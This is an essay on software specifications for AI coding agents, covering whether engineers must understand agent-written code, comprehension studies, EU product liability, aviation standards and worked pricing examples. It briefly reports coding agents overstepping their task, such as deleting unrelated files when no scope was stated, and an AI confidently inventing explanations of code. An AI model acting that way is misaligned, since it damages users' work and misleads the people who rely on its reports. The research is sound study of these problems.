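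Reading all of a large program's tests is difficult. Bun's test run on Linux included 60,624 tests. At a minute each, one person would need about 1,010 hours, or 25 working weeks, to read them. Each test may be clear, but nobody could remember them all or notice what was missing. A specification such as "Only the uploader can delete a photo" takes a few seconds to read, and a colleague from customer support might well ask whether staff can delete photos too.

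Examples also leave out the reasons behind them. Suppose the photo app has a passing test in which a member of staff tries to delete a photo and the app blocks it. The test might record a decision to protect users' privacy, or an agent might have generated it from what the program happened to do. A new engineer who wanted to let staff delete photos couldn't tell which from the test alone. If someone had written one of Eisele's short decision records, it would show which it was.

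## The view that engineers must still understand the code they answer for

A decision record helps only with the questions its author thought to answer. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) went further, arguing that the most important knowledge about a program cannot be documented at all. He considered the programmers' understanding the main product of programming, and the code and its documentation secondary. People who take a similar view today conclude that whoever answers for a program must understand it, however good the specification.

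### Naur's theory of a program

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a person must know the rule that force equals mass times acceleration, see how it applies to a pendulum and to a planet, and recognise other situations like these.

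A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the outside world and why it is the way it is. They can also work out how to change the program when the world changes, and Naur thought documents were least adequate for this. To meet a new demand, the programmer has to notice that it resembles something the program already does. Naur believed nobody could write down the criteria for such a resemblance, any more than for the resemblance between two faces or two tunes.

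Suppose the photo app already removes a user's photos when they close their account. When the stranger complains about the passport picture, a programmer who knows the app well may realise that this code does most of what the staff need, including deleting copies from other people's albums. A newcomer might write a second delete function that leaves those copies in place.

Naur's main evidence was the history of a compiler. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language, and received the annotated code, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice from the group that had written it. In several major cases, the second group proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler and would have destroyed its simplicity. The original group saw the problem instantly and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers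 later took over the extended compiler without the original group's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

His other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers at individual installations had documentation and full guidance, yet regularly ran into difficulties that the first group solved easily.

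Naur considered a program dead once the team that had its theory was disbanded. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results until somebody needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. He considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to discard the code and solve the problem from scratch. Di Santi and Monperrus are also willing to discard code, but they would have an agent rebuild it from the specification, whereas Naur wanted people to rebuild it so that they would understand the result.

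Two cases without a comparison group cannot show that documents never suffice. The compiler's documentation described the facilities that the second group overlooked, so the group had the information but didn't use it. An agent can reread all the documentation before every change. Partly for this reason, *Knowledge as Code* reaches the opposite conclusion to Naur's. It argues that agents remember nothing between sessions, so the theory has to be recorded outside them, mainly in code that people and machines can inspect and run. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for well-written prose with the code embedded in it.

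Still, what happened to the compiler also seems to happen to programs that agents maintain. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers report that agents often add new logic on top of old code instead of reorganising it. One says that AI avoids changing the existing structure "even when it wrote that structure itself".

### Ewerlöf's exceptions

Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that a person has to answer for what an AI produces, because the AI cannot be fined or imprisoned, and that "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." That person needs to understand the code to predict what the system will do and to repair it when the AI fails. Ewerlöf, who builds software with AI and denies being against it, also regards code as a side effect of reaching clarity about a problem, so an engineer who hands over the coding may never reach that clarity.

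In the essay's summary, Ewerlöf accepts unread code for proofs of concept, software for personal use, and cyber attacks, where the attacker knowingly puts other people at risk. The full list adds throwaway automation when the budget covers only checking the results, such as a batch of images that anyone can inspect. But most software that companies pay engineers to write tolerates much less risk, for example in healthcare, finance and aviation.

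Even there, Ewerlöf wants people to vary their attention, spending more time on code if a failure would reach many users, spread to other parts of the system or go unnoticed for long. By that standard, someone should study the photo app's delete function but could skim the layout of its upload page. Osmani also bases the amount of reading on how much harm a failure would do. The two disagree over whether good checks can replace understanding when that harm would be serious.

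One person can be accountable for a system without understanding it personally, so Ewerlöf moves too quickly from accountability to understanding. An airline's chief executive answers for its aircraft without understanding the software in the engines, but can call on people who do. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) similarly accept in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* that a gap in one person's knowledge does no harm to a software team if a colleague can fill it. They use "cognitive debt" for the gap between what people understand and what their work requires them to understand. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) also treats this debt as a property of the team, and accepts that developers have always worked with incomplete knowledge. But if nobody has read the code, there may be no colleague who can explain it.

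Bad design may also make agents slower, dearer and less reliable, so even a team that reads nothing has a reason to care about it. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and an agent has to read the code it is going to change. Suppose the app's rule about who may delete a photo appears in eight separate places, and an agent changing the rule has a 2% chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is

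$$1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%,$$

compared with 2% if the rule appears once. Practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review describe a vicious circle in which complicated code makes a system harder to reason about, and further changes make it more complicated. These are accounts, not measurements, and a team could pay an agent to tidy up. A rising bill for the same kind of change would be one warning that people could notice without reading any code.

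### Experiments on understanding

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested what people know about code they did not write. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with a small AI model, and read only the description of a third. They then searched all three for bugs the experimenters had planted.

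| | Wrote it alone | Made it with AI | Read only its description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time per bug found, adjusted for experience and task | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| False alarms, as a share of all marked bugs | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The last column is closest to the situation of a team that reads specifications and not code. These participants had read what the method was supposed to do and could see the description while they searched. They still missed a third of the bugs and took more than twice as long over each one as people who had made the code with AI. (The unseen code had five planted bugs and the rest had four, so the columns are not perfectly comparable.)

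Using AI cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15 and added only half a minute to the search. But each program was a single method that the participants had worked on shortly before, and some of them expected the added search time to grow with larger programs. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

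In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students a somewhat larger task, building a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, and the rest had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they then did much worse on questions about their own code, even though they could review each edit and read the agent's summaries. Those who pasted in the instructions and accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least.

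All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. After adjusting for the quality of that starting code, Balepur and colleagues found that the students who had written their own code did better.

The loss also appears in simple memory tests. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own program immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used AI. In a later test, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. But remembering a line is a poor test of understanding, since an experienced engineer may know a system well without remembering any of its code.

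These experiments mostly compare writing code with prompting for it, so they are weaker evidence about reading it. But the students who could review every edit still fell behind. Asking engineers to read more code might therefore restore only part of what they lose when they stop writing it.

### Understanding during incidents

Engineers most need to understand a system when it has failed and they have to work out why under pressure. The evidence that unread code makes this harder is mostly testimony. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, most of them articles by practitioners. One makes the plausible but unmeasured claim that a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system becomes a four-hour "forensic investigation" when nobody does.

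Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, worries that engineers will have less experience when a hard incident arrives that AI tools can't solve. Engineers used to learn how their systems fail from routine incidents, many of which the tools can now diagnose and fix by themselves. The usual measure, average time to recovery, could hide this problem. Suppose a company has 95 routine incidents a year that take 30 minutes each and five hard ones that take four hours each. If AI cuts the routine ones to five minutes but the hard ones start taking eight hours, the average still falls from about 41 minutes to 29.

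Surveys offer some support for this view, but their results are hard to interpret. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck has moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The survey was for Undo, a company whose business is finding the causes of faults. Stokel-Walker reports in *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026) that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. This doesn't show that AI code fails more often than handwritten code, because the figure includes any organisation that has had even one such outage.

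Software that people read also fails. On 13 November 2026, the US aviation regulator grounded all departures for over four hours, and Microsoft's email service was down the same day. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, attributes that month's major outages to systems that people had written and reviewed in the traditional way. Microsoft's outage came from a faulty fix that had been running worldwide for more than three months.

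### Reading code and asking an agent about it

In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) thinks a process in which nobody reads the code needs only to be better than the one it replaces, because programmers who read code also miss errors. He does not claim that any such process is better yet. His first reaction to the idea was more doubtful. Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*, had announced in July that he read none of his agents' code and relied on tests and other constraints, and Seemann asked how Martin could know the code was correct. Martin has since revised how he works.

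This is a good reply to anyone whose only reason for wanting people to read code is to find bugs. It is a weaker reply to Naur, who didn't think reading was enough to give people the theory of a program either.

Another reply is that engineers can ask an agent to explain the code when they need to understand it. Developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* already do this. When they can't understand a bug, they give it to an agent to analyse and fix, then run their tests again. This may be adequate for a misaligned button, but for a harder fault, the team depends on the agent's diagnosis and on tests that already failed to catch the bug.

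An agent's explanation is most useful when people can test it. An engineer could ask what happens to a shared photo when its owner closes their account, then close a test account and see. Questions about why the code behaves as it does are harder. An agent can read the code and report that staff can't delete photos, but if nobody recorded why, it can only guess whether this was deliberate. One of Tavantzis and colleagues' sources warns that an AI may confidently make up an explanation, when an honest "I don't know" would do less harm.

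### Testing the compiler analogy

Programmers trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and Kleppmann expects people to treat AI-written code the same way once it comes with a proof. As Osmani objects, an agent's output varies from run to run, but variation alone would not matter. Two compilers often turn the same source code into different machine code, and programmers accept both because both do what the source code says. If $B(p)$ is the set of behaviours that the rules of the language allow for a program $p$, a correct compiler satisfies

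$$B(\text{compile}(p)) \subseteq B(p) \quad \text{for every valid } p.$$

When an agent writes the code, a specification takes the place of $p$. Nobody has shown that agents satisfy this condition for specifications in general. Even an agent that always satisfied it could produce a bad program from a prose specification, because prose allows so many behaviours. Some programming languages, such as C, have a milder version of this problem. The rules of C leave the results of certain operations undefined, and compilers sometimes handle those operations in ways that surprise programmers.

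Compilers also have many more users than any one program an agent writes. If a compiler mistranslates a certain kind of loop, some of its thousands of users will probably notice, and one repair fixes the fault for everybody. The photo app's delete function exists only in that app, so fewer people are likely to notice a fault in it. When a compiled program crashes, a debugger can usually show the programmer which line of source code is responsible. But an agent's mistake may concern something the specification never mentioned, in which case there is no line of the specification to trace it to.

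The analogy therefore works well for code with a machine-checked proof, as far as the proof extends, but poorly for code that an agent writes from prose. People also read more machine code than the analogy implies, since engineers examine it when they need more speed or are looking for a security flaw.

### What the engineer decides instead

Osmani wants code review to keep a person who decides what to release and answers for it. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer examines nearly every change, and the share of changes that receive substantial comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong, so it raises few false alarms, but that figure doesn't measure how much it misses. The automated reviewer can't approve changes, so a person does that and chooses how closely to look.

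An engineer in this position is responsible for deciding what the software must do, which checks would expose a failure, and whether the results are good enough to release. The failure with the passport picture came from a wrong decision about what the software must do, so reading the delete function would not have helped somebody who agreed with the rule.

Choosing what to check is harder to do without understanding the code. Suppose the app stores small previews of photos on a different server. A tester who doesn't know this would have no reason to test whether deleting a photo also deletes its preview. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) expects agents to provide the knowledge of software engineering and people to provide the knowledge of the organisation. The previews show why that division may not work. To see that this check is needed, someone has to know both that users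 expect a deleted photo to be gone and that a second copy exists.

Some teams try to understand their code well enough without going back to reading all of it. One proposal in Tavantzis and colleagues' review is that at least one person must fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes live. Another is to have the author explain how the change normally works, how it can fail and why they chose this approach. A developer can also set up an agent that quizzes people about the code and blocks the change until they can explain it. One source says people should keep especially close control over logins, payments, data deletion and database migrations.

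### Who is liable

Seemann imagines an engineer in court who blames the model for a bug but admits approving the release. The judge replies, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I can sentence you." Seemann cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as evidence that individual developers can end up taking the blame.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a response to StrongDM's method, describes companies' position as less clear. If security software fails because of an error that no person saw, the blame could fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company that developed the model or the company that sold the product. A customer who learns that agents wrote and tested the software has no accepted standard for judging whether the tests were sufficient. Sellers still use the disclaimers they used when people reviewed the code. A seller could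 offer a warranty tied to its test results, but as of February 2026 nobody had done so.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will soon settle part of this question. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and the law firm Covington (2025) confirms that it covers software and AI. This liability doesn't depend on whether anybody read the code. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a company can't escape liability by showing that the code satisfied its own specification.

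Ana could bring a claim if a faulty delete function destroyed her private photos, because consumers can claim for lost data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The stranger in the passport picture would have more difficulty, because distress counts only if it amounts to a medically recognised psychological injury. Manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while they control the software (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A team that regenerates its program would take on this risk with every new version.

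Understanding the program becomes useful once a case reaches court. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts can order a company to present its evidence in an easily understandable form. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. To rebut this presumption, a company will need good records or somebody who can explain what its software does.

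As of early December 2026, member states have until 9 December to adopt the rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 8 December. Not every country will be ready. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

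### Tracing requirements in aviation

Aviation has much more specific rules about how people must check code. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that the software in an aircraft is fit to fly. For critical software, developers who follow it must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace the code back to a requirement, and explain or remove any code that doesn't trace to one.

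The amount of checking depends on how much harm a failure could cause. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the photo app's corrected rule said that users may delete a photo if they uploaded it or are on the staff. Three tests would be enough: one with an uploader who isn't on the staff, one with a staff member who didn't upload the photo, and one with someone who is neither.

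Developers can't fully trust even a compiler at this level. They must check whether it has added machine code that they cannot trace directly to the source code, and verify any such additions. They may use a tool in place of a human check, but if nobody will verify the tool's output, they first need evidence that the tool is dependable enough for the job. Such evidence would be hard to produce for an agent that can judge the same code differently on two occasions.

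DO-178C also covers design decisions that don't follow directly from what the customer asked for. Developers must record these as "derived requirements" and give them to the people who assess safety. If an online shop worked this way, an agent could not just treat "us-ca" as "US-CA". Somebody would have to add that choice to the requirements, and somebody else would have to consider what could go wrong.

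## What a good specification must contain

The most common fault in a specification is an omission. *SLR-Eval* (2026) examines 58 design proposals from seven open-source projects, including Linux and Python, together with the maintainers' reviews. Omissions made up 58% of the faults the maintainers found. The rest were ambiguities, inconsistencies and ideas that would not have worked. When 23 AI agents reviewed the same proposals, they did worst on omissions, catching 23% of them on average.

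A standard list of parts makes omissions easier to notice, because someone has to fill in each section or decide that nothing belongs there. The examples in the table are for the photo app.

| Part | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People can share photos with friends without harming anyone in the picture | Nobody notices that a rule works against the purpose |
| Required behaviour | Users can upload, view and delete photos | The agent guesses which features to build |
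| Invariants | Every photo has exactly one owner | Closing an account leaves photos that nobody can delete |
| Interfaces | Other apps can request a photo by its number and receive a JPEG | An update changes the format and the other apps stop working |
| Errors and edge cases | If an upload breaks off, the app keeps none of it | Half a photo appears in an album |
| Limits on security and performance | A private link expires after an hour, and an album opens within a second | An old link still shows a private photo |
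| Out of scope | No photo editing, and no changes to the billing system | The agent builds or changes things that nobody asked for |
| Acceptance criteria | The app accepts a 9 MB photo and refuses an 11 MB one | People disagree about whether the work is finished |
| Reasons for decisions | The app shrinks photos to save storage costs | Nobody knows if the limit can go up when storage gets cheaper |

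### What each part prevents

A specification should state the problem it is meant to solve. This is easy to leave out because no test checks it, but a reader needs it to see that a rule won't work. *SLR-Eval* gives an example from Kubernetes, a system that assigns programs to computers. Suppose two jobs each need four graphics processors and only four are available. If each gets two, they wait for each other. A proposal to prevent this still assigned processors one at a time and held them until the job had enough, so two jobs could block each other until a timeout released the processors. An agent could have implemented the proposal perfectly without solving the problem. The reviewers could tell it would fail because they knew what it was for.

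Agents complete far fewer tasks when requirements are missing. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it had only the client's first request and the supplied files, 49% when it could first question a simulated client, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same three conditions. Some of the improvement probably came from interface details, such as how to start the program, because a program fails any test that can't run it.

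Even careful specialists leave out edge cases. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* compared two open-source implementations of mobile network standards and found 60 cases in which the standards left something open and the two programs behaved differently. One gap concerned a message about a session no longer active. Two programs that handle such a message differently may each work well alone but fail when they have to work together.

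Stating security requirements helps, but they have to fit the rest of the specification. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gave an agent relevant requirements from a security manual before it wrote code for 59 small tasks. The share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%. The number that also passed every functional test rose only from 12 to 18, which could be chance. In a second experiment, one program failed because it required passwords of at least eight characters and the test used "pass1". The task had not set a minimum length. Farinha wrote the manual and generated only one program per task in each condition, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

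"Out of scope" covers both features the program shouldn't have and things the agent shouldn't touch while building it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often agents did more than they were asked, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement.

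Reasons and past decisions matter most when the code doesn't reveal them. *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) describes eight tasks that each depended on two or three earlier team decisions. Agents followed 46% of these decisions, weighted by importance, when they had only the code, and 95% when they could also see the team's records. On tasks where the code already showed every relevant decision, they followed them all with or without the records. But when a team regenerates its code, the next version may not show the same decisions. The team also can't rely on agents to supply the reasons, since the agents in *SLR-Eval* met only 11% of the reviewers' points about scope, rationale and high-level decisions.

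### Di Santi's five parts

Di Santi arranges a specification under five headings:

$$S = (R, C, I, T, O).$$

The order-pricing program from Di Santi's regeneration experiment shows what belongs under each.

| Part | Content in the pricing specification |
|---|---|
| $R$: requirements | Add up the items, apply the discount and the tax, and reject unknown jurisdictions |
| $C$: contracts | No negative totals or taxes, no discount larger than the subtotal, and subtotal − discount + tax = total |
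| $I$: interfaces | The program receives prices in cents, quantities and a jurisdiction, and returns four whole numbers |
| $T$: tests | Orders with hand-checked answers, random orders checked against the contracts, and comparisons between versions |
| $O$: objectives | A response within a millisecond for 99% of orders, and no floating-point arithmetic |

Contracts include invariants, and tests serve as acceptance criteria. The schema has no heading for purpose, for what is out of scope, or for reasons. *AgentSWE* (2026) uses a different set of four headings: goal, interface contract, constraints, and resources. The goal must explain what counts as serving the user. There is no heading for reasons or tests in the *AgentSWE* schema.

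Di Santi's actual specifications are better than the schema in this respect. The one for the authorisation program opens with a purpose and rules out a general-purpose policy language. It also explains that the conflict between Dave's two rules is intentional, which could stop somebody from "correcting" it. The pricing specification explains that its rounding rule matches common accounting practice, so a reader would know that the rule could change if a country's tax office required a different one. People who adopt the schema should add headings for this kind of information, since the next author may not think to include it.

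### One order, two totals

Suppose the first draft of the pricing specification reads: "Apply the discount and the sales tax. The subtotal minus the discount plus the tax must equal the total." A customer places a $100 order with a 10% discount and 8% tax. (In Di Santi's version, the 10% discount starts at $5,000.) One program calculates the tax after taking off the discount, and another calculates it on the full $100:

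$$100 - 10 + 0.08 \times 90 = 97.20,$$

$$100 - 10 + 0.08 \times 100 = 98.00.$$

Both programs satisfy the draft and all of Di Santi's contracts about amounts, so checking random orders against those contracts would never expose the difference. Even a program that gave no discount and charged no tax would pass. Testing an order with a hand-checked answer would reveal the mistake, but only if the person who worked out the answer knew which method was right.

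The second draft adds: "Calculate the tax on the subtotal minus the discount." The total is now $97.20.

A specification must define how and when the program rounds fractions of a cent. A 10% tax on a $1.25 order comes to 12.5 cents, and the program has to charge either 12 or 13. "Round to the nearest cent" doesn't settle which, because both are equally near. The timing also affects the total. If a customer buys three items at $1.25 and the program rounds exact halves to the nearest even cent, it charges 36 cents in tax when it taxes each item separately and 38 cents when it taxes the whole order.

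The third draft therefore reads: "Work in whole cents. Calculate the discount on the whole order and round it. Then calculate the tax on what remains and round that. Round an exact half to the nearest even cent." With $d$ for the discount rate and $t$ for the tax rate,

$$\text{discount} = \text{round}(\text{subtotal} \times d),$$

$$\text{tax} = \text{round}((\text{subtotal} - \text{discount}) \times t),$$

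$$\text{total} = \text{subtotal} - \text{discount} + \text{tax}.$$

The tax on the $1.25 order is now 12 cents, and the $100 order still costs $97.20. Di Santi's specification contains all of these rules, so it settles both questions.

It still has a gap that a reader would notice only by comparing the requirements with the interface. The requirements mention dollars, euros, yen and Bahraini dinars, and set all amounts in each currency's smallest unit, but the interface has no field for the currency. The 5% discount starts at 100,000 units, which is $1,000 in dollars but only 100 dinars, or about $265, because the smallest unit of the dinar is a thousandth of a dinar. This causes no errors yet because the tax table covers only places that use dollars or euros. If somebody added Bahrain to that table, its customers would get the discount on much smaller orders.

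### Whether to include how

Monperrus wants a specification to describe what a program does, not how it does it. A sentence that names a data structure, a library or a programming language feature is probably too detailed. Sentences about inputs, outputs and conditions should stay valid when a better model builds the program differently.

Osmani (2026), in *How to write a good spec for AI agents*, also starts with what to build and why, but then adds much about how to build it. He recommends naming exact technologies and versions, and covering six areas: commands, testing, project structure, code style, version control, and boundaries. The boundaries specify which actions the agent should always take, which it must ask about, and which it must never take.

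Much of Osmani's list is about how the agent should work, so the two positions conflict less than they seem. A team can keep these instructions in a separate file, much as Spec Kit separates the technical plan from the specification. Some also matter less when nobody reads the code. Naming conventions, for example, may still help an agent navigate the code, but they no longer help a human reviewer.

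Adding more structural rules can also do harm. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites research in which agents' test pass rate fell by an average of 27 percentage points as tasks added constraints such as required layers. It also cites research in which an architecture document made a model's code fit the intended design better. Both findings are plausible. More rules give an agent more ways to fail, but a team may still need the code to follow the design.

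Monperrus's rule is too strict for properties that ordinary use doesn't reveal. One of Osmani's examples is a requirement to protect passwords with bcrypt, a method of scrambling them. Until somebody stole the database, users would see no difference between a program that did this and one that stored passwords as plain text. Di Santi's ban on floating-point arithmetic is similar. Floating-point arithmetic represents most decimal fractions inexactly, so adding 0.1 and 0.2 typically gives slightly more than 0.3. The ban is unnecessary in principle, because the formulas already determine every correct answer, but the error might affect one order in a million and escape the tests, whereas a tool can search the code for floating-point instructions in seconds.

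A rule about how to build something belongs in the specification if breaking it would do harm that tests of behaviour are unlikely to catch, or if something outside the program, such as an existing database, depends on it. Otherwise the agent should be free to choose.

### Four ways to write the same rule

The pricing rules could take several forms, which differ in how much they settle and in who can check them.

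| Form | Example | What it settles | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Take off the discount, then add the tax." | The general idea, and the reasons if the author gives them | Anyone who knows the business |
| Structured prose | "WHEN a customer places an order THE SYSTEM SHALL subtract the discount before calculating the tax." | What the program does, and when | The same people, after a short explanation |
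| Examples | "$100 order, 10% discount, 8% tax: total $97.20." | Only the cases listed | Anyone who knows the business |
| Formal notation | $\text{tax} = \text{round}((\text{subtotal} - \text{discount}) \times t)$ | Every valid order, once the author defines "round" | People who know the notation |

Prose is the easiest to read and the easiest to misread. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) lists three kinds of ambiguity that earlier research found most damaging. They are easy to produce in a shop's rules:

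- In "new customers and members get 5% off", "new" may or may not apply to members.
- In "if the discount exceeds the limit, reduce it", "it" could be the discount or the limit.
- In "refund the customer with a voucher", the voucher could be the refund or something the customer already has.

Structured prose restricts the grammar and sometimes the vocabulary of a specification, so the writer has to name the event and the response. The review *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026) found 45 studies that used it for qualities such as security and performance. But a writer can follow a fixed sentence pattern and still leave out a necessary detail. "WHEN a customer places an order THE SYSTEM SHALL apply the discount and the tax" doesn't specify which to apply first. For a $100 order with a $10 discount and 8% tax, the total could be $97.20 or $98.00.

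An accountant who has never seen a formula for rounding can immediately check an example of it. But one example rarely determines a rule. If 12.5 cents becomes 12, the program might be rounding half cents to the nearest even cent or dropping fractions. A second example, in which 13.5 cents becomes 14, rules out dropping fractions. So people have to choose examples that exclude wrong rules. Ten more examples with whole numbers of cents wouldn't help, because both rules leave those amounts unchanged.

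Formal notation covers every case, but it can still express the wrong rule or only part of the right one. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives an example of property-based testing, which checks a general rule on thousands of random inputs. Its test for a sorting program checks only that the items are in order, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Readers may be less likely to question a rule written in code or symbols, because it looks exact. According to the article, a full formal specification of a messy real-world application is also often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

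A team can write an important rule in several forms: prose for the reason, a formula for the rule, and a few examples that an accountant has checked. The forms may contradict each other, but a machine can check the formula against the examples. If the formula gives $98.00 and the accountant's example gives $97.20, somebody has to find out which is wrong before an agent builds anything.

### Testing the specification itself

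Monperrus proposes three tests of quality that don't need formal notation. The first is length. A specification should have fewer than 1,500 words or take less than 15 minutes to read, and a section that makes sense only alongside another needs restructuring. The specification for Monperrus's bootstrapped agent is well within the limit at 926 words. StrongDM's Attractor has about 34,900 words and would take three to six hours to read at the speeds Monperrus assumes.

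A longer specification isn't necessarily more useful to an agent. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) compares a specification of about 1,597 lines generated by Kiro with one of about 193 lines generated by Google's Gemini. The longer one did not consistently lead to better programs. The right amount of detail also depends on the work. Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) reprints advice from the publisher O'Reilly that the specification for a small task should include a goal, a few examples, what is out of scope and clear acceptance criteria. Predictable work, such as moving data between systems, justifies more detail. For exploratory work, the article recommends stating what must and must not happen and leaving the outcome open.

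A limit of 1,500 words is sensible for a specification of one component, but a large product would need many such specifications, and the team would have to check that they fit together. The missing currency field shows that even the parts of one short specification can fail to fit together.

The second test is completeness. Monperrus suggests listing every tool call, every exchange with another program and every error condition in the generated code, and checking whether the specification describes each one. Making that list requires reading the code, so a team that doesn't read code would need an agent to do it. The check also can't reveal a feature that is missing from both the code and the specification, such as a way for staff to delete photos in the photo app.

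*Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a way to measure completeness without a list. A tool changes correct outputs into wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs that the specification rejects}}{\text{wrong outputs tried}}.$$

This measure exposed gaps in a formal specification that expert reviewers had called strong, though the result depends heavily on which mistakes the tool tries. Changing any one of the four numbers in the correct answer for the $100 order breaks the accounting rule, so even the first draft of the pricing specification rejects every such change and scores 100%. But it accepts the mistake a real programmer would make, because that mistake changes the tax and the total together.

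The third test is Monperrus's comparison of independently built programs. Programs may disagree because of a bug rather than a gap in the specification, and programs that agree can all be wrong. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, ran 48 agent-written programs for the same specification on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. A few of the shared failures came from ambiguous wording about angles, but most came from a geometry mistake. The programs had to decide if three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

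Using different models helps only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had groups of five programs vote on each answer. Voting achieved 44% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all five programs came from one model.

Different programs can also contain the same wrong guess, as Paltenghi and Chandra's failed rebuilds seemed to. A teaching example, UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, concerns a program that limits how often clients can make requests. Each client has a balance of tokens that refills over time up to a maximum, and each request uses some. Six agents built the program from a short description that didn't rule out requests using zero or fewer tokens. The intended rule was to reject a request that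 used zero tokens, but all six programs accepted it, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Five also accepted a request that used minus one token, and in four of those the request pushed the client's balance above the maximum.

UT Austin's remedy is to have an agent list the normal, borderline and invalid cases, with the possible outcomes of each, before it writes any code. A person then chooses among the outcomes. In the example, the person decides that a request that needs more than the maximum balance can never succeed, so the program must not tell the client to try again later. This is better than waiting for programs to produce different results, because the person also sees the cases where every agent would have made the same guess.

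### What makes a specification legible

A specification can be in plain English and still mislead the person who needs to check it. An accountant reading "500000" and "10%" in Di Santi's discount table might think that the 10% discount starts at $500,000. It starts at $5,000, because the amounts are in cents. The program needs whole cents, but the table that people approve should show dollars, and a tool can convert between them.

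A legible specification lets the right reader work out what the program will do in a particular case and notice if that is wrong. Exceptions need to be next to the rules they change, because a reader who approves "only the uploader can delete a photo" on page 2 may never reach the exception on page 40. Each term needs one meaning throughout. The specification also has to separate decisions that need approval from details that don't, or readers will focus on the wrong things.

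UT Austin's finished table has one row for each decision, listing the case, the possible choices and the approved rule. The person reviews these rows and any conflicts the agent reports, and reads code only where the risk justifies it. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that keeps decisions as separate, editable records and links each one to the code that implements it. To see what changed since the last version, a reader can then check a few records instead of comparing two long documents.

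Researchers know little about which notations people understand. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned experiment with five specifications, each written in both Lean and another formal notation. Someone other than the author will write questions about them from a plain-English description of the intent. Each set will include a question that the specification doesn't answer, to see if readers can tell. The experiment will also use a specification with one deliberately wrong clause, which should catch readers who answer from what they expect to see.

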